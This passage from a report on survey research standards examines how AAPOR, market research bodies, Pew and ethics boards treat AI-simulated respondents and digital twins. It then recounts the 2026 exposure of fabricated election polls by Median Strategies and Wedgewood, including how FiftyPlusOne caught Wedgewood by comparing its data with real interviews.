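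The report includes an example statement for a study based on 500 synthetic responses, with the date, the characteristics the researchers tried to represent, the name of the product and a warning that synthetic responses have no margin of error. Most readers would understand that no one had been interviewed. But the figure of 500 is not very informative. Elsewhere in the report, the task force advises against counting AI responses at all, because the number depends on technical details and indicates little about quality. Verasight, for example, barely reduced its error by simulating ten times as many citizens.

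The statement also mentions that researchers reviewed the model's specifications and the distribution of its answers. That meets the requirement to describe human oversight, even if nobody compared the answers with those of real people.

| What a reader might want to know | AAPOR's position |
|---|---|
| Whether AI generated the answers | Required at release |
| How many people answered | Required at release |
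| Whether researchers validated the output | Required at release, but they may state that this is unknown |
| Sample size behind each group's result | Required within 30 days of a request |
| Model version, settings and prompts | Recommended by the task force |
| Known biases of the model | Recommended by the task force |
| Error in each group | Not listed |

A simulation can therefore meet every requirement while badly misrepresenting the groups within it. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the overall result was exactly right, but support was off by 30 points in each group. The researchers could label that simulation correctly, describe how they made it and report that they had checked the overall result, and readers would still have no reason to suspect that the group figures were wrong.

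Reporting the sample size for each group does not solve this problem and could even mislead readers. In an ordinary survey, readers who see that a result is based on 30 Black Republicans can expect a large sampling error. A simulation can produce 3,000 Black Republicans for a few dollars, and the code doesn't specify whether simulated respondents count toward the sample size. If they do, the group with the least human data could appear to have the most reliable result.

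Disclosure still has some value, because someone who knows that a model produced the answers can look up how well such models have done for similar groups or ask the researchers for a comparison with people. But most readers of a news story will do neither. In their checklist, Kutzner and colleagues go further than AAPOR's code by asking for results in each group.

### Market research and Pew's own rule

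Market researchers mostly report to private clients and have their own associations, including the Insights Association in the United States. In *Code in Action*, Courtright explains how the association's existing code applies to synthetic data, without adding new rules. Courtright sits on the association's standards committee and is an executive at a research company.

The guidance covers the people whose data go into a simulation more fully than AAPOR's does. Someone who answered a survey about shampoo probably did not expect a company to build a digital twin from the answers. Courtright thinks such reuse may be a material change from the purpose the person agreed to, so consent forms should mention modeling and simulation in plain terms. If an old form doesn't cover them, researchers should "carefully assess" whether to include the data, but they are not told to leave the data out or ask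 the person for consent again.

Companies should also anonymize the data before they build a model, and check whether its output could identify anyone. This is harder for a digital twin than for a panel of invented shoppers, because a twin is useful for its detail about one person. Removing the person's name from a two-hour interview about their job, family and church may not be enough to hide who they are.

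Courtright wants companies to tell buyers whether findings come from people, synthetic participants or both, and not to present simulated answers as equivalent to human ones "without appropriate validation". The guidance doesn't define appropriate validation, so a vendor could cite a close match on topline results, which would be weak evidence of accuracy for a client's target group. Courtright's term "synthetic participants" also conflicts with AAPOR's definition, so a company that follows both associations' rules may have to describe the same product in two ways.

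The Pew Research Center has a stricter policy for its own work. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that Pew does not use AI "to create or model synthetic public opinion". Pew's researchers use AI to write code and categorize open-ended answers, and they describe any meaningful use in their reports. Two days after Deane's post, Pew published its comparison of synthetic surveys with real ones, so the rule evidently allows researchers to study simulations. It prevents Pew from presenting simulated responses as public opinion. Other organizations can adopt the same rule but are not required to.

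### When an ethics board has a say

Universities in the United States have institutional review boards, which assess the ethics of research on human subjects before it begins. Rothschild and colleagues summarize the federal definition of a human subject as a person about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with them, or identifiable private information. The definition covers only living people, so it excludes simulated participants.

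A study that invents personas from census percentages and collects no answers from anyone may therefore need no review. If the researchers also survey people for a human benchmark, those people are human subjects, but the board usually considers how the survey treats them, not whether the simulation is accurate. A simulated study of deaf patients could escape review because it included no deaf people, even though a wrong result might affect their care. Lin's proposal that boards also consider harm to the simulated group would fill this gap.

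A digital twin is more likely to come under review, because interviewing someone for two hours is an interaction and the transcript probably contains identifiable private information. The board can then ask what the participant agreed to, including whether researchers may ask the twin new questions.

Public datasets such as Toubia's are harder to classify. A researcher who downloads answers without names has not interacted with the participants and may not know who they are. But Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI can sometimes identify people in anonymous data, infer sensitive traits, or generate information that participants never provided. They conclude that people may still be human subjects when a researcher applies AI to old or apparently anonymous data. A twin built to predict opinions that a person was never asked about clearly generates such information, so a researcher would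 be wise to ask the board whether review is necessary.

The task force also recommends telling participants, during informed consent, when researchers will use an outside AI company's system that may keep or train on their data. This matters for twins because their prompts contain a real person's answers. For risky or unfamiliar uses, participants should get a separate explanation and, where feasible, a chance to opt out. Rothschild and colleagues cite the sociologist Matthew Salganik's view that board approval is a minimum standard. By that reasoning, a researcher whose study needs no review still has to consider whom it might harm.

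### Who is bound, and what happens on a breach

AAPOR expects all public opinion researchers to follow its code, but only its members and those of its affiliated chapters pledge to do so. Organizations that join its voluntary Transparency Initiative take on the same requirements in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure*, including those on AI. A startup that sells simulated customers to advertisers may have no connection to AAPOR or the initiative.

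Anyone can report a violation by any person or firm, including nonmembers, and AAPOR keeps the complaint confidential. AAPOR's standards chair and associate chair reviewed a complaint about a survey that the researcher Gilbert Burnham had published in *The Lancet* in 2006, and recommended that a committee examine the evidence and his response. The code itself sets no penalty, but members under formal investigation have to provide enough detail for another researcher to evaluate their study.

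This process suits a dispute over how a known researcher conducted a study, but is less useful against an anonymous company during an election campaign. In August 2026, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies admitted to inventing polls in Wisconsin, Nevada and California, according to ABC News' *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026). One poll put Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of a rival. Her campaign shared it, and the *California Post* covered it. Median called the project a "short-term social experiment" and closed its website without revealing who was behind it.

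In a statement that week, AAPOR (2026) condemned the polls and called the responses "simply made up", since no one had answered any questions. The polls were not necessarily silicon samples, since anyone can invent a poll by typing numbers into a table without running a model. Morris (2026) warns that AI has made it trivial to forge a poll's paperwork and its results for each group, but this is a general remark, not a finding about Median.

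AAPOR's code already prohibited fabrication, but a voluntary code cannot stop someone who does not intend to follow it. The polling industry's practice of disclosure did limit the damage. *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne, which collect polls from many firms, excluded Median's because the company had not published basic information about itself and did not answer their questions.

Another firm, Wedgewood Polls, appeared in June, got past the same checks and kept up its deception until October. *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the firm told the *Times* who its pollsters were, how they found and weighted respondents, and who paid for the work. Major averages included its polls for months. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in Michigan, said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll in June put her support in single digits. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication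 the day after the firm admitted it.

Such false paperwork is not new. In 2010, the website Daily Kos accused its pollster, Research 2000, of fraud. According to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, the firm supplied a methodology statement and a sample questionnaire with each invented poll.

*FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026) describes how raw data helped to expose the firm Wedgewood. Wedgewood claimed to have surveyed Mississippi voters through an online platform and sent FiftyPlusOne the individual responses. The investigators paid the same platform $900 for 600 real interviews and compared the two files. In the real file, about half of the respondents' ID numbers began with a hyphen, and the interview numbers closely followed the time of submission. Wedgewood's file did not fit these patterns. Its respondents also matched the state's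 population surprisingly well before any weighting.

Wedgewood then admitted that almost all its polls were fake. The firm contrasted its one real survey with "synthetic data" in the statement quoted in Raw Story's *Pollster scrambles amid looming investigation exposing their whole operation* (2026). Market researchers also use "synthetic data" to mean simulated answers, but the phrase doesn't establish that Wedgewood used a language model.

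Individual responses might also expose undeclared synthetic respondents. In the Lithuanian audit, a simple classifier separated simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly, though a few simulated answers mixed into a real survey would probably be harder to find. AAPOR's code lets researchers withhold a dataset for up to a year after publishing their findings, so a pollster could follow the code and still keep the responses private until long after an election.

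The quickest penalties have come from outside the profession. The *Times*, FiftyPlusOne and others removed Wedgewood's polls. FiftyPlusOne has also permanently banned The Public Sentiment Institute, which admitted to inventing how some of its respondents would vote. Exclusion hurts a pollster that depends on publicity, but it works only for published election polls. A company or city that buys a private report has to rely on what the vendor discloses or ask for the individual responses itself.
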